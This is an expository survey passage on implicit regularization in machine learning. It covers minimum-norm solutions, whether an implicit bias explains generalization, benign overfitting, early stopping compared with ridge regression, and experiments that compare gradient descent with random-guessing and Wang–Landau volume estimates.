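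One way to tell an informative regularizer from a trivial one is to fix the recipe for constructing it, apply that recipe to a new dataset, and compare the predicted solution with the one training reaches. A recipe that simulates gradient descent would pass this test, so the formula should also be short. If it needs as many numbers as the network has parameters, it could simply list the endpoint of training. Another test is to change only the initialization. A function built around one endpoint will fail when training ends elsewhere, while distance from the initialization still works in least squares.

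These checks matter in practice for the method of Rudoler and colleagues, which estimates the regularizer from a network's training dynamics and can use weights, activations and data as features. A regularizer that flexible will describe the runs it was fitted to, so I would trust it as an account of selection only if it also predicted other runs.

### Where the minimum norm is right, or nearly right

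Some results also show that a fixed function describes the selection in nonlinear networks, but only in restricted settings. In very wide networks with suitably large initial weights, the weights barely move during training, so the output is nearly linear in them and the least-squares argument applies. *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning* (2025) cites a result that, in this regime, ReLU networks with one input minimize a measure of size based on the learned function's second derivative.

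When training starts from small weights, which then move a lot, the cleanest case is orthogonal data. In *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) study networks with one hidden layer whose training inputs have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular. They prove that gradient flow from a balanced start reaches zero loss, and that as the start shrinks to zero, the endpoint approaches a zero-loss solution that minimizes the Euclidean norm of all the weights taken together. Perpendicular inputs remove the effect behind Vardi and Shamir's counterexample, because fitting one example no longer changes a neuron's response to another.

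For three such inputs with outputs 3, 4 and −2, the smallest-norm solution uses one neuron for both positive outputs and another for the negative one. Half its squared norm is √(3² + 4²) + 2 = 7. If separate neurons fitted the 3 and the 4, this value would be 3 + 4 + 2 = 9.

The theorem therefore requires a neuron with a positive output weight that is active on every positive example from the start, and a matching neuron for the negative examples. With k positive examples, a random neuron meets the first condition with probability 2^(−(k+1)), which is about one in 8.6 billion for k = 32.

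Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, work out what happens at realistic widths. They proved that as the start shrinks, training becomes a series of jumps, with long plateaus in between, and they give an algorithm that predicts the jumps without any training:

1. For each neuron, list the examples on which it is active at the start and whose output has the same sign as the neuron's output weight.
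2. Let each neuron grow at a rate proportional to the square root of the sum of y² over the examples on its list that no neuron has fitted yet.
3. The first neuron to reach full size fits all the remaining examples on its list at once. Remove them from the other lists and continue from step 2.

With the outputs 3, 4 and −2, a neuron active on both positive examples grows at a relative rate of 5, faster than neurons active on only one of them, which grow at rates of 3 and 4. If the network has no neuron active on both, one neuron fits the example with output 4 first and another later fits the example with output 3, which leads to the larger solution. In an experiment with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the times the algorithm predicted.

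At these widths the endpoint is usually not the minimum-norm solution, but Town and colleagues show that it is rarely far from it. When all the outputs have the same absolute value, the endpoint's squared norm is at most five times the minimum, with high probability for large datasets. Their algorithm does well on the checks above, since it uses activity lists and output sizes to predict the endpoint on new data and works for different random starts. But like Greedy Low-Rank Learning, it is a procedure and not a function that ranks solutions.

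Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023) found in *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* that the minimum-norm result does not always hold beyond orthogonal data, though Boursier and colleagues had expected it to. In their setting, a single "teacher" neuron produces the correct outputs, and every input lies within 45 degrees of the teacher's weight vector. From a vanishingly small initialization, gradient flow learns the teacher exactly, with all the active neurons pointing the same way, so the hidden weights have rank one. For some datasets, a rank-two network fits the training data with a smaller norm, so training minimizes rank rather than norm, as it often does in matrix completion.

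*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary gradient descent on high-dimensional random data, where examples are nearly orthogonal. It assumes that the effective dimension is at least a large multiple of the square of the number of examples. Its simplest model is a single ReLU neuron, which can fit positive outputs but can do no better than output 0 where the correct output is negative. The neuron starts with small weights and is active on every example. After one step it becomes inactive on the negative examples and stays inactive on them, so the rest of training is linear regression on the positive examples.

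Lai and colleagues find that the distance between the endpoint and the minimum-norm solution is, up to constants, √(n₋/Λ), where n₋ is the number of negative examples and Λ is the average squared length of an input. They describe this as very close because Λ is huge in high dimensions, but the minimum-norm solution is also very short there, with length of order √(n₊/Λ), where n₊ is the number of positive examples. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the distance is therefore a roughly constant fraction of the solution's length, however high the dimension.

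An example with two data points shows where the gap comes from. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the outputs are 1 and −1, and training starts at (0.01, 0.01) with a step size of 0.5. The first step leads to (0.505, −0.495). The second data point is now inactive, so the second weight never changes again, and training ends at (1, −0.495). Gradient flow would have stopped the second weight at 0 and ended at (1, 0). The gap arises because the first step overshoots 0, and a smaller step size would shrink it.

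For this model, we should therefore use the description in Lai and colleagues' theorem. Of the points that fit the positive examples, training selects the one nearest to the result of the first gradient step. This description is exact under their assumptions, and we can apply it to new data without running the rest of the training. The minimum-norm solution is harder to find because it also depends on which negative examples constrain it, and Lai and colleagues have no explicit formula for that.

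## Does naming the regularizer explain generalization?

The claim that training minimizes some regularizer is separate from the claim that this is why the trained model predicts well on new data. Training can minimize a regularizer and still predict badly, as the minimum-norm solution of x1 + 2·x2 = 5 does when the true parameters are (5, 0). Training might also generalize without minimizing any regularizer. Dauber, Feder and colleagues looked for such cases in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (2020).

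### A setting where the optimizer provably generalizes

They chose *stochastic convex optimization*. Each example z defines a convex loss f(w; z) of the parameters w, and the examples are independent draws from an unknown distribution. The goal is to minimize the expected loss, which is the average of f(w; z) over the distribution. Stochastic gradient descent starts at zero, takes one step per example, and outputs the average of the points it visits.

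In this setting, stochastic gradient descent generalizes. If no gradient is longer than ρ, then with T examples and the right step size, its expected loss is on average at most Bρ/√T above that of the best parameters of norm B or less. With B = ρ = 1 and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.01, however many parameters there are.

An arbitrary minimizer of the training loss is not guaranteed to generalize. Shalev-Shwartz and others showed in 2009 that it can fail on problems where minimizing the loss plus a suitable penalty succeeds. So the choice among minima matters, yet stochastic gradient descent does well on these problems without an explicit penalty. An implicit preference for small norms would be the obvious explanation, so these problems are a fair place to test it.

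### A convex loss on which training misses the nearest minimum

The main construction of Dauber and colleagues has only two parameters. The loss at w is half the squared distance from w to the ray of points (a, 1) with a ≥ 0, measured in a skewed geometry where a displacement (p, q) has squared length p² + pq + q². This loss is convex and smooth, and its minima are exactly the points of the ray. The minimum nearest to the origin in ordinary distance is (0, 1).

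Gradient flow from (0, 0) doesn't end there. In the skewed geometry, the closest point on the full horizontal line through the ray has first coordinate w1 + ½(w2 − 1). At the origin this is −½, which is not on the ray, so the closest point of the ray is its end, (0, 1). While that remains true, the flow is

dw1/dt = −w1 − ½(w2 − 1)

dw2/dt = −½w1 − (w2 − 1).

At the origin the right-hand sides are ½ and 1, so the parameters move to the right as well as up. The solution is

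w1 = ½(e^(−t/2) − e^(−3t/2)) and 1 − w2 = ½(e^(−t/2) + e^(−3t/2)).

This phase ends when w1 = ½(1 − w2), at t = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when the parameters are at about (0.19, 0.62). After that, the closest point is in the interior of the ray and the gradient is (0, ¾(w2 − 1)), so the parameters move straight up and end at about (0.19, 1).

The least-squares proof fails here because the gradients don't stay in a fixed subspace perpendicular to the set of minima. Dauber and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size also misses the nearest minimum, even if we average its iterates.

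A second loss, ½(w2 − 1)², is half the ordinary squared distance to the whole line w2 = 1. From the origin, training on it moves straight up to (0, 1). Both endpoints minimize both losses, so by the two-point overlapping mechanism, a regularizer that describes both runs has the same value at each. Suppose it is also *strongly convex*, so that its value at the midpoint of any two points is below the average of its values at those points by at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared distance between them. Then its value at the midpoint of the endpoints, about (0.10, 1), is lower than at either endpoint. The midpoint also minimizes both losses, so training fails to minimize the regularizer on at least one of the two problems. This rules out the squared Euclidean norm and every other strongly convex regularizer that stays the same across problems.

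Theorem 2 of the paper extends this to almost any fixed regularizer. The regularizer must not be constant away from zero, and a point with a high penalty must not have points with much lower penalties arbitrarily close to it. For every such regularizer, there is a convex problem on which stochastic gradient descent ends at a point with a higher penalty than some other point whose training loss is no larger. The proof shortens the ray to a segment. If the segment has length b < 0.19, gradient flow ends at (b, 1), so we can choose where training ends by choosing b, and then rotate the construction. Vardi and Shamir reached a similar conclusion for a ReLU neuron, but the loss in Theorem 2 is convex.

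### Regularizers that depend on the distribution

A defender could choose a different regularizer for each problem. The examples above can't rule that out. Each has only one loss function, so training always ends at the same point and Belabbas's trivial regularizer works. Dauber and colleagues therefore let the regularizer depend on the data distribution, but not on the training sample.

Theorem 3 gives a single distribution that is a counterexample for every strongly convex regularizer. For each regularizer, with probability at least 1/10, some point has a lower penalty than the output of stochastic gradient descent and no larger training loss. A June draft of *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (2020) outlines the proof. The parameters form many separate planes, and each example moves the parameters within a random plane, in one of two directions chosen at random. The two possible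 resulting points have the same loss on every example but are a distance of order η apart, where η is the step size. After T examples, two equally likely samples can lead to outputs whose squared distance is of order Tη². With the usual step size of order 1/√T, this distance doesn't shrink as T grows. A strongly convex function can't be close to its minimum at two points so far apart.

Regularizers that are not strongly convex are harder to rule out, because some of them describe almost any algorithm. For example, the penalty could be 0 inside a ball that contains all the algorithm's outputs and 1 outside it. Dauber and colleagues therefore had to define what it means for a regularizer to *explain* generalization. They argue that if the regularizer is the explanation, then every parameter setting whose training loss and penalty are both no higher than the trained model's should be guaranteed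 to generalize, without further facts about the problem.

The guarantee fails if the set of competing solutions is *statistically complex*. A set is statistically complex if, for some distribution of convex losses, with probability at least 1/10 over a sample of a given size, it contains a point that fits the whole sample perfectly but has an expected loss above a given threshold. Knowing only that a solution belongs to such a set and fits the data therefore doesn't ensure that it will do well on new data.

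Theorem 4 gives a distribution for which this happens with every regularizer. With probability at least 1/10, the solutions that compete with the output of stochastic gradient descent are statistically complex, even for samples twice as large as the training sample. The random pushes place the output at a random corner of a high-dimensional cube, and all the corners have the same training loss. Any regularizer ranks these corners. At least half the time, the output ranks no better than half of the corners, and then all of those compete with it. Feldman showed in 2016 that the corners of such a cube are statistically complex, and the draft shows that any half of them is too.

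So no regularizer can support a proof of generalization that works for every convex problem and uses only the training loss and the penalty. But Theorem 4 doesn't show that stochastic gradient descent overfits, since we know it generalizes here. Nor does it show that the competing solutions do badly on the problem at hand, because the distribution on which they do badly can be a different one. The threshold is also tiny, of order 10⁻⁵ for the usual step size. And the theorem requires the number of parameters to be at least a fixed fraction of the number of examples. With far more examples than parameters, the training loss is close to the expected loss everywhere in a ball, so knowing that the solution is in the ball is enough to prove that it generalizes.

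Generalization in these constructions can be explained without a regularizer. Each step uses a fresh example, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss. Dauber and colleagues also point out that their constructions are *stable*, meaning that changing one training example barely changes the output.

### Does the model class rescue the explanation?

One reply is that nobody trains on arbitrary convex functions. Implicit regularization comes from an optimizer together with a class of models, so a theorem about an optimizer on arbitrary objectives is irrelevant. This fits the conclusion of Bartlett and colleagues' survey *Deep learning* that the optimization method and the parametrization are both crucial to selecting a solution.

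For linear least squares, distance from the initial parameters is a fixed regularizer, which answers the objection that none exists. That objection is harder to answer for nonlinear models, as the ReLU neuron shows.

The reply also partly answers Theorem 4, because we don't need a guarantee for every convex problem. Suppose we only want to predict with a linear model, and some parameter vector of norm B produces all the outputs exactly. Then the minimum-norm fit has norm at most B, and classical bounds for linear models of bounded norm imply that its test error goes to zero as the number of examples grows. In this case the norm does explain generalization, together with the model class and the absence of noise.

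But Theorem 4 also leads us to expect that combination. The reply shows that a regularizer can be part of an explanation, but doesn't identify the rest. Passing the test of Dauber and colleagues isn't enough to explain generalization either. A minimum-norm fit passes the test because its set of competing solutions contains only itself, and a single point isn't statistically complex for large samples and a fixed threshold. The fit can still predict badly. We also need to know which properties of the data make a small norm useful.

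### When fitting the noise does no harm

Once the outputs contain noise, a small norm can't be the whole explanation, as the survey argues. Many classical bounds depend on the size of the fitted function but not on how the inputs are distributed. Such a bound must also hold if we test the model on the training inputs with fresh noise in the outputs. An interpolating solution reproduces the training noise there, so its excess error equals the noise variance, and the bound can't fall below that however many examples we have.

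Nevertheless, some models fit noisy data perfectly and still predict almost as well as possible, which is called *benign overfitting*. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for minimum-norm fits. Let λ1 ≥ λ2 ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Let k be the smallest number of leading directions we can set aside so that the sum of the remaining variances is at least a constant times n times the largest of them, where n is the number of examples. If k is well below n, noise of variance σ² adds to the test error, up to constant factors,

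σ²·(k/n + n/R), with R = (Σ λi)² / Σ λi²,

where both sums run over the remaining directions. R is a kind of count of these directions, and equals their number if they all have the same variance. So the noise does little harm when there are few important directions and far more than n unimportant ones. To keep the signal as well, it is enough that the sum of all the variances, divided by the largest, is small compared with n.

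For example, suppose one direction has variance 1, 10,000 others have variance 0.0001 each, and n = 100. Then k is 1, R is 10,000, and the noise adds about (0.01 + 0.01)·σ². To fit an error of 1 in one output, the minimum-norm solution spreads it over 10,000 tiny weights. On a new input, their contributions mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.01. A hundred such independent errors add up to about 0.1, and squaring this gives the n/R term, 0.01. With only 200 low-variance directions, n/R would be 0.5, and fitting the noise would substantially increase the error on new inputs.

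The unimportant directions also act like a ridge penalty on the important ones, with a strength equal to the sum of the unimportant directions' variances. The survey calls this *self-induced regularization* and warns against confusing it with implicit regularization, because it comes from the data rather than the optimizer. Gradient descent favors solutions with a small norm, and the input variances determine whether the noise such a solution fits has little effect on its predictions or distorts them.

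The conditions for benign overfitting are quite restrictive for infinite-dimensional data with fixed variances. Overfitting is benign if the variances λk fall like 1/(k·ln²(k+1)), which is barely fast enough for their sum to be finite, but not if they fall like 1/k^α with α > 1. Finite-dimensional data meet the conditions much more easily, provided that the dimension grows faster than the sample size n and the inputs have a small amount of variance in every direction. The proofs also assume that the components of the input along the principal directions are independent.

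*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gives a similar bound for minimum-norm fits in any norm. The bound increases with the norm of the true parameters. For example, preferring a small ℓ1 norm helps more when the true parameters have a small ℓ1 norm, which the training method does not guarantee.

### When the minimum-norm solution predicts badly

The *Laplace kernel* compares two inputs through a function that decays exponentially with their distance, at a rate set by the kernel's bandwidth. Regression with this kernel is linear regression on infinitely many features of the input, and no choice of bandwidth helps it generalize. For one-dimensional inputs, Bartlett and colleagues compare the minimum-norm fit to a rope hanging from nails at the data points.

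With a very large bandwidth, the fit joins neighboring points by straight lines. Suppose the true function is zero and the outputs are random noise of +1 or −1. Along a line from height p to height q, the average squared error is (p² + pq + q²)/3, which averages ⅔ over the noise. More data makes the lines shorter but leaves the error at ⅔. With a very small bandwidth, the fit has narrow spikes at the data points and is zero elsewhere, so it is wrong wherever the true function isn't zero. The survey cites a theorem that in any fixed odd dimension, no bandwidth, even one chosen after seeing the data, makes the error vanish as the number of data points grows.

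The minimum-norm solution can do poorly even without noise. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, construct a problem in which only one direction affects the output. That direction has a small variance, n^(−0.9), and a large true weight, n^0.45, so the outputs have variance 1. There are at least n² − 1 other directions, and their variances add up to about 1.

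The irrelevant directions act like a self-induced ridge penalty of about 1, while the squared inputs along the relevant direction add up to about n·n^(−0.9) = n^0.1. The fit therefore learns a fraction n^0.1/(n^0.1 + 1) of the true weight. For n = 10,000 that is 72%, which leaves a squared error of about 0.08. Lowering the error to 0.008 takes around 10^10 examples. Stopping early doesn't help, since there is no noise to avoid fitting.

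Wu and colleagues prove that one-pass stochastic gradient descent has an error of order log n/n on this problem, while gradient descent has an error of at least order n^(−0.2) at any stopping time. But with the theorem's step sizes, the one-pass error is at least about exp(−n^0.1/log n), which is 0.76 for n = 10,000. By this estimate, the one-pass method overtakes the minimum-norm fit only at around 10^30 examples. The result proves that the minimum-norm solution isn't always the best choice for clean data, but it gives no practical reason to prefer a single pass.

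### Early stopping compared with an explicit penalty

If the implicit regularizer resembles a familiar penalty, we can also compare how well the two predict. Wu and colleagues compare gradient descent with ridge regression on linear problems with noisy outputs. When they set the stopping time in inverse proportion to the ridge penalty λ, the excess error of gradient descent is at most a constant times that of ridge regression, whatever the true parameters are. Ali and colleagues had extended their factor of 1.69 to prediction error only for true parameters with no preferred direction. The new constant is not explicit and depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, and the proof assumes independent input components.

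Ridge regression, however, can be much worse than early stopping, even with the best λ. In a direction of curvature s, ridge regression leaves a fraction λ/(s + λ) of the signal unlearned, while gradient flow stopped at time 1/λ leaves e^(−s/λ). When s = 10λ, these fractions are 9% and 0.005%. When s = 0.1λ, both methods learn only about 9% of the signal, so they filter out the noise in that direction about equally well. Early stopping therefore does better when most of the signal lies in high-curvature directions. In one example where the variances fall like 1/i² and the true parameters are heavily concentrated on the leading directions, gradient descent's error falls like n^(−0.92), whereas no guarantee for ridge regression can be better than n^(−0.8).

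Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They assume random true parameters with no preferred direction, and prove that early-stopped gradient descent never quite reaches the error of optimally tuned ridge regression, except in trivial cases. Under their assumption, the best fraction of the signal to learn in every direction is s/(s + λ*), where λ* is a single optimal penalty. Ridge regression learns exactly this fraction. Gradient flow learns 1 − e^(−st), which can match it for at most one value of s. With λ* = 1, stopping at t = 0.69 gives the ideal 50% for s = 1, but 94% instead of the ideal 80% for s = 4.

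They also show that if we add the penalty λ* to the loss and take small enough steps, the test error falls at every step and approaches the optimum, so there is no reason to stop early.

The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues ignore constant factors, and ridge regression's advantage here is only a constant factor, at most the 1.22 that Ali and colleagues found. Which method is better depends mostly on the assumption about the true parameters. Stark and Steinberger say that their results no longer hold if, for example, the true parameters point along the leading direction of the data. Early stopping can do better by a factor that grows with n when the signal is concentrated in strong directions, while ridge regression is slightly better if the signal has no preferred direction.

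Whether gradient descent or one-pass stochastic gradient descent generalizes better depends on the input variances. If they decrease quickly and without large gaps, as in a power law, the error of gradient descent is at most a constant factor larger. It can also be much smaller, because a single pass may have too few steps to learn the directions with low variance. Variances of this kind also prevent benign overfitting. Wu and colleagues note that multi-pass stochastic gradient descent includes both methods as special cases, since we can stop after one pass or take tiny steps that follow gradient flow. With the best settings, it is therefore at least as good as either.

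Researchers have begun to extend these comparisons beyond linear regression. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) relates the iterates of mirror descent to explicit penalties based on the Bregman divergence, and derives error bounds for early-stopped runs. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that with an ideal stopping time, the excess error of gradient descent, in both predicted labels and predicted probabilities, goes to zero as the sample grows whenever the logistic model is correct. The guarantee does not extend to runs that never stop. On separable data, such a run approaches the maximum-margin classifier, and its predicted probabilities go to 0 or 1 even for inputs whose labels are truly uncertain.

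## Is it the optimizer or the architecture that selects?

If trained networks generalize because the optimizer is biased toward certain solutions, they should generalize worse when fitted to the same data by a method without that bias. Researchers have tested this by replacing the optimizer while keeping the network and the data the same.

The first experiments to replace the usual optimizer used fairly similar methods. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports training VGG13, a convolutional image classifier, with thirteen optimizers, eleven of them gradient methods. With every optimizer, the network did far better on new data than a linear model. But all thirteen improve the parameters step by step from a starting point, so they could still share a bias toward the same kind of solution.

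Geiping and others removed only the randomness in 2022. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) reports their finding that full-batch gradient descent with explicit regularization can perform about as well as stochastic gradient descent. Mini-batch noise may still have an effect, since the explicit regularization could be having the same one.

### Guess and Check on up to 32 images

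In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks without using gradients. They fitted LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, to between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. For Guess and Check, they repeatedly drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 until a network classified all the training images correctly. A network of this size can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet the guessed networks were about as accurate as those trained by stochastic gradient descent, and much more accurate than linear models. They therefore proposed the volume hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) cautions that the tasks were very simple.

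The agreement also depends on how Chiang and colleagues compared the networks. As with linear classifiers, scaling up the weights after a perfect fit lowers the loss without changing the predictions. They therefore computed the loss after normalizing each layer's weights, and compared only networks with similar normalized losses. In their slides on the work, they acknowledge that without this restriction stochastic gradient descent would do much better than guessing, because most guessed networks have higher losses. This is a substantial concession to the view that the optimizer selects, because if gradient descent reliably finds low-loss solutions that random guessing rarely finds, it does prefer some of the solutions that fit.

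For larger training sets and more classes, guessing takes too long, so Chiang and colleagues used local searches. One changed a single weight at a time, and another tried random changes near the best solution so far. The resulting networks generalized about as well as those from gradient descent. But a local search doesn't sample solutions in proportion to their volume, and Chiang and colleagues say these experiments don't directly support the hypothesis.

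Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced much of the agreement to the initialization. Using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, they collected 2,000 fitted LeNets for each method. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, the average test accuracy was 82.8% for Guess and Check and 83.6% for stochastic gradient descent. With the usual initialization, which makes the weights smaller in larger layers, stochastic gradient descent reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check stayed about the same.

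The scale affects gradient descent but not Guess and Check, because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without additive constants by the same positive number changes the size of its output but not its predicted labels. In a five-layer network, drawing the weights from between −1 and 1 instead of −0.2 and 0.2 multiplies each layer by 5 and the output by 5⁵ = 3,125. An image that the network barely classified correctly, with y·f(x) = 0.01, then has y·f(x) ≈ 31, where the slope of the logistic loss is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ instead of about ½. Gradient descent therefore practically stops once it has fitted all the images, and its margins stay small.

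Peleg and Hein compared trained and guessed networks at similar normalized losses by stopping properly initialized runs after a single epoch. The trained networks were still more accurate on average. Peleg and Hein also started stochastic gradient descent from guessed networks that already fitted the data perfectly. The extra training improved test accuracy in almost all cases, and the final networks were about as good as those trained from an ordinary start. This is strong evidence that the optimizer contributes something, since each network was compared with its own starting point, with the same architecture and data.

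### Varying the width and depth

Peleg and Hein also asked how a larger network affects gradient descent and Guess and Check. If both change in the same way, the architecture can explain the change, but if only gradient descent improves, the optimizer must be involved. They tested LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network on up to 32 images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10.

Stochastic gradient descent improved with width in every case. Guess and Check stayed nearly the same, as did its probability of fitting the data with a single guess. So wider networks did better because gradient descent found better solutions in them, with larger margins. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessed networks also improve with width, but they compared networks at equal normalized loss, dividing the output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. This exaggerates the size of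 wide layers. For example, the 100×100 identity matrix leaves every vector's length unchanged but has a Frobenius norm of 10.

Peleg and Hein instead divided by the largest gradient of the output with respect to the input, measured over the training and test images. With this normalization, wider guessed networks performed worse than narrower ones with the same loss. Because the two normalizations lead to opposite conclusions, they base their own conclusion on the average accuracy of all the networks that fit the training data, which needs no normalization.

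When they added layers, by contrast, Guess and Check got worse and stochastic gradient descent got worse or stayed the same, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. Guesses were also less likely to fit the data in deeper networks, which they take as a sign that these networks tend to produce more complex functions. But they note that random networks can also be biased toward giving every input the same label, which would make it harder to fit two classes. They don't claim that depth hurts in general, since deep networks do well with enough data.

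Alexander and colleagues proved nearly the reverse for matrix factorization. As width grows, Guess and Check eventually generalizes no better than a random draw that ignores the data, whether the activations are linear or nonlinear. With linear activations and a normalized Gaussian prior, it approaches perfect generalization as depth grows. Their experiments showed the same contrast between wide and deep factorizations.

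A 2×2 matrix with three known entries, all equal to 1, shows why. Write the matrix as a product of two random factors. At width 1, the product has rank one, so the missing entry must be 1. At very large width, each entry is a sum of many random terms, so by the central limit theorem the suitably scaled entries become independent Gaussians. The three known entries then contain no information about the fourth, and a random fit fills it with a random number.

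Adding more factors has the opposite effect. In a product of many random matrices, the largest singular value outgrows the others exponentially, so the product gets close to rank one and the missing entry of a typical fit gets close to 1. The normalization keeps the product as a whole from exploding or vanishing.

Gradient descent from a small initialization also tends to find low-rank matrices, including at large widths. Alexander and colleagues describe their result on width as the first canonical case where Guess and Check is provably inferior to gradient descent. However, depth helps random sampling in matrix factorization because it favors low-rank matrices, and the target is assumed to have low rank. An image classifier's target may not match what depth favors, which may be why Peleg and Hein found that depth hurts.

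### Measuring volume without guessing

Guess and Check is practical only for tiny training sets, because the chance of fitting every example falls quickly as the data grow. The *Wang–Landau algorithm*, developed in statistical physics, can estimate the relevant volumes without waiting for a lucky guess. It divides parameter settings into cells according to their performance on the training and test data, and gives every cell the same initial volume estimate. It then takes a random walk through the settings, changing a few parameters at a time. A move from a cell with estimate g to one with estimate g′ succeeds with probability

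min(1, g/g′),

and after each step the algorithm multiplies the current cell's estimate by a factor f > 1. Suppose one cell is really 1,000 times as large as another. The walk keeps landing in it and raising its estimate, which makes it harder to enter. The two cells get equally many visits only when their estimates also differ by a factor of 1,000. Once the visits are roughly even, the algorithm replaces f with √f and continues, until f is almost 1.

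Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used this approach on networks with ordinary continuous weights. At each level of training loss, they compared the test performance of the solutions that dominate the volume with the average over many runs of stochastic gradient descent:

| Task | Training examples | Parameters | High-volume solutions compared with gradient descent |
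|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals of colored points | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Much better |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Better |
| MNIST | 250 | 362 | Better |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 43,604 | Better |
| Electronic properties of polymers | about 450 | 38,501 trainable | Slightly better or similar |

These results are stronger than the volume hypothesis requires, because gradient descent did worse than volume alone would predict. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had already reported that the dominant solutions on a spiral task had high test accuracy, which rose with network depth. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports an even larger advantage in *grokking*, where a network generalizes only long after fitting the training data. Gradient-based optimizers can get trapped there in solutions that generalize badly, and an optimizer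 based on Wang–Landau sampling removed the delay.

The advantage depends on width, however. On a version of the spiral task with 250 training points, it shrank as Yang and colleagues widened the network from 30 to 1,000 units per layer, and disappeared at 1,000. They used Adam for this comparison because stochastic gradient descent did much worse. They saw a similar trend on the house-price, MNIST and polymer data.

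Yang and colleagues compared solutions with a very low loss, which leaves volume less to explain than in Guess and Check. In classification, a network can label every training example correctly and still have a fairly high loss, as most guessed networks do. On MNIST, the test accuracy of the dominant solutions kept rising until the training loss was about 0.02. If the weights have limited size, a loss that low requires large margins, and Peleg and Hein credit gradient descent with finding large margins. So volume could favor good solutions among those with very low loss, while gradient descent still gets training to that loss.

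### Does the gap close with more data?

Pakman and colleagues suggest that dataset size explains why the results conflict. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and found a large advantage for gradient descent, while Yang and colleagues mostly used more and found no advantage. This explanation is plausible because each new example rules out a larger share of the bad solutions than of the good ones. Suppose 99% of the volume that fits the data has an error rate of 20%, and the other 1% has an error rate of 1%. On average, 30 more examples leave 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%, of the bad volume and 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, of the good volume. The good solutions then make up about 86% of what remains. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured the volumes of minima and report the same pattern. Minima that generalize well can be very small when data are scarce, and they become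 relatively large as the data increase.

To test the idea, Pakman and colleagues ran the Wang–Landau algorithm on convolutional networks in which every weight is +1 or −1, so volume is a count of networks. The smallest architecture has 2^75,958 of them. They compared a base network, a deeper one and a wider one with 151,862 weights, on 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes). Each step usually flipped three to nine weights. Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and sometimes exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

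Among the networks that fit all the training images, the counts have a sharp peak at one test accuracy, where a random fit would almost certainly land. The table gives this accuracy first, followed by that of full-batch gradient training, both in percent:

| Network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
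| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

The gap shrinks from 21–30 percentage points with 30 images to 5–14 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the data grow. The peaks also narrow with more data, so the fits become more alike in test accuracy.

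The gap shrinks mostly between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, the gap on MNIST widens for the deeper network, from 8.3 to 12.6 points. The gap relative to mini-batch training widens in three of the six cases, but only by about a point or less, while accuracy varied by several points between some runs.

A gap in percentage points also has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, so it helps to compare errors. With 30 MNIST images, random fits made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training. With 600, they made 1.9 to 2.2 times as many, so gradient training's advantage grew by this measure. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.5–1.7 to 1.2–1.6. In all six cases, gradient training with 300 images was also more accurate than random fits with 600, so switching to gradient training improved accuracy more than doubling the data did.

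Still, the architecture clearly accounts for much of the accuracy on new images. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. With 600 MNIST training images, random fits of the base network reach 75.0%, a gain of 65 points over chance, compared with 78.5 for gradient training. With 30 images, the gains are 18.5 and 48.7 points. No optimizer guided the random fits, so their advantage over chance must come from the data together with the architecture and its binary weights.

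Full-batch training was more accurate than mini-batch training in 16 of the experiment's 18 comparisons. The randomness of mini-batch steps therefore can't be the source of gradient training's advantage in these networks.

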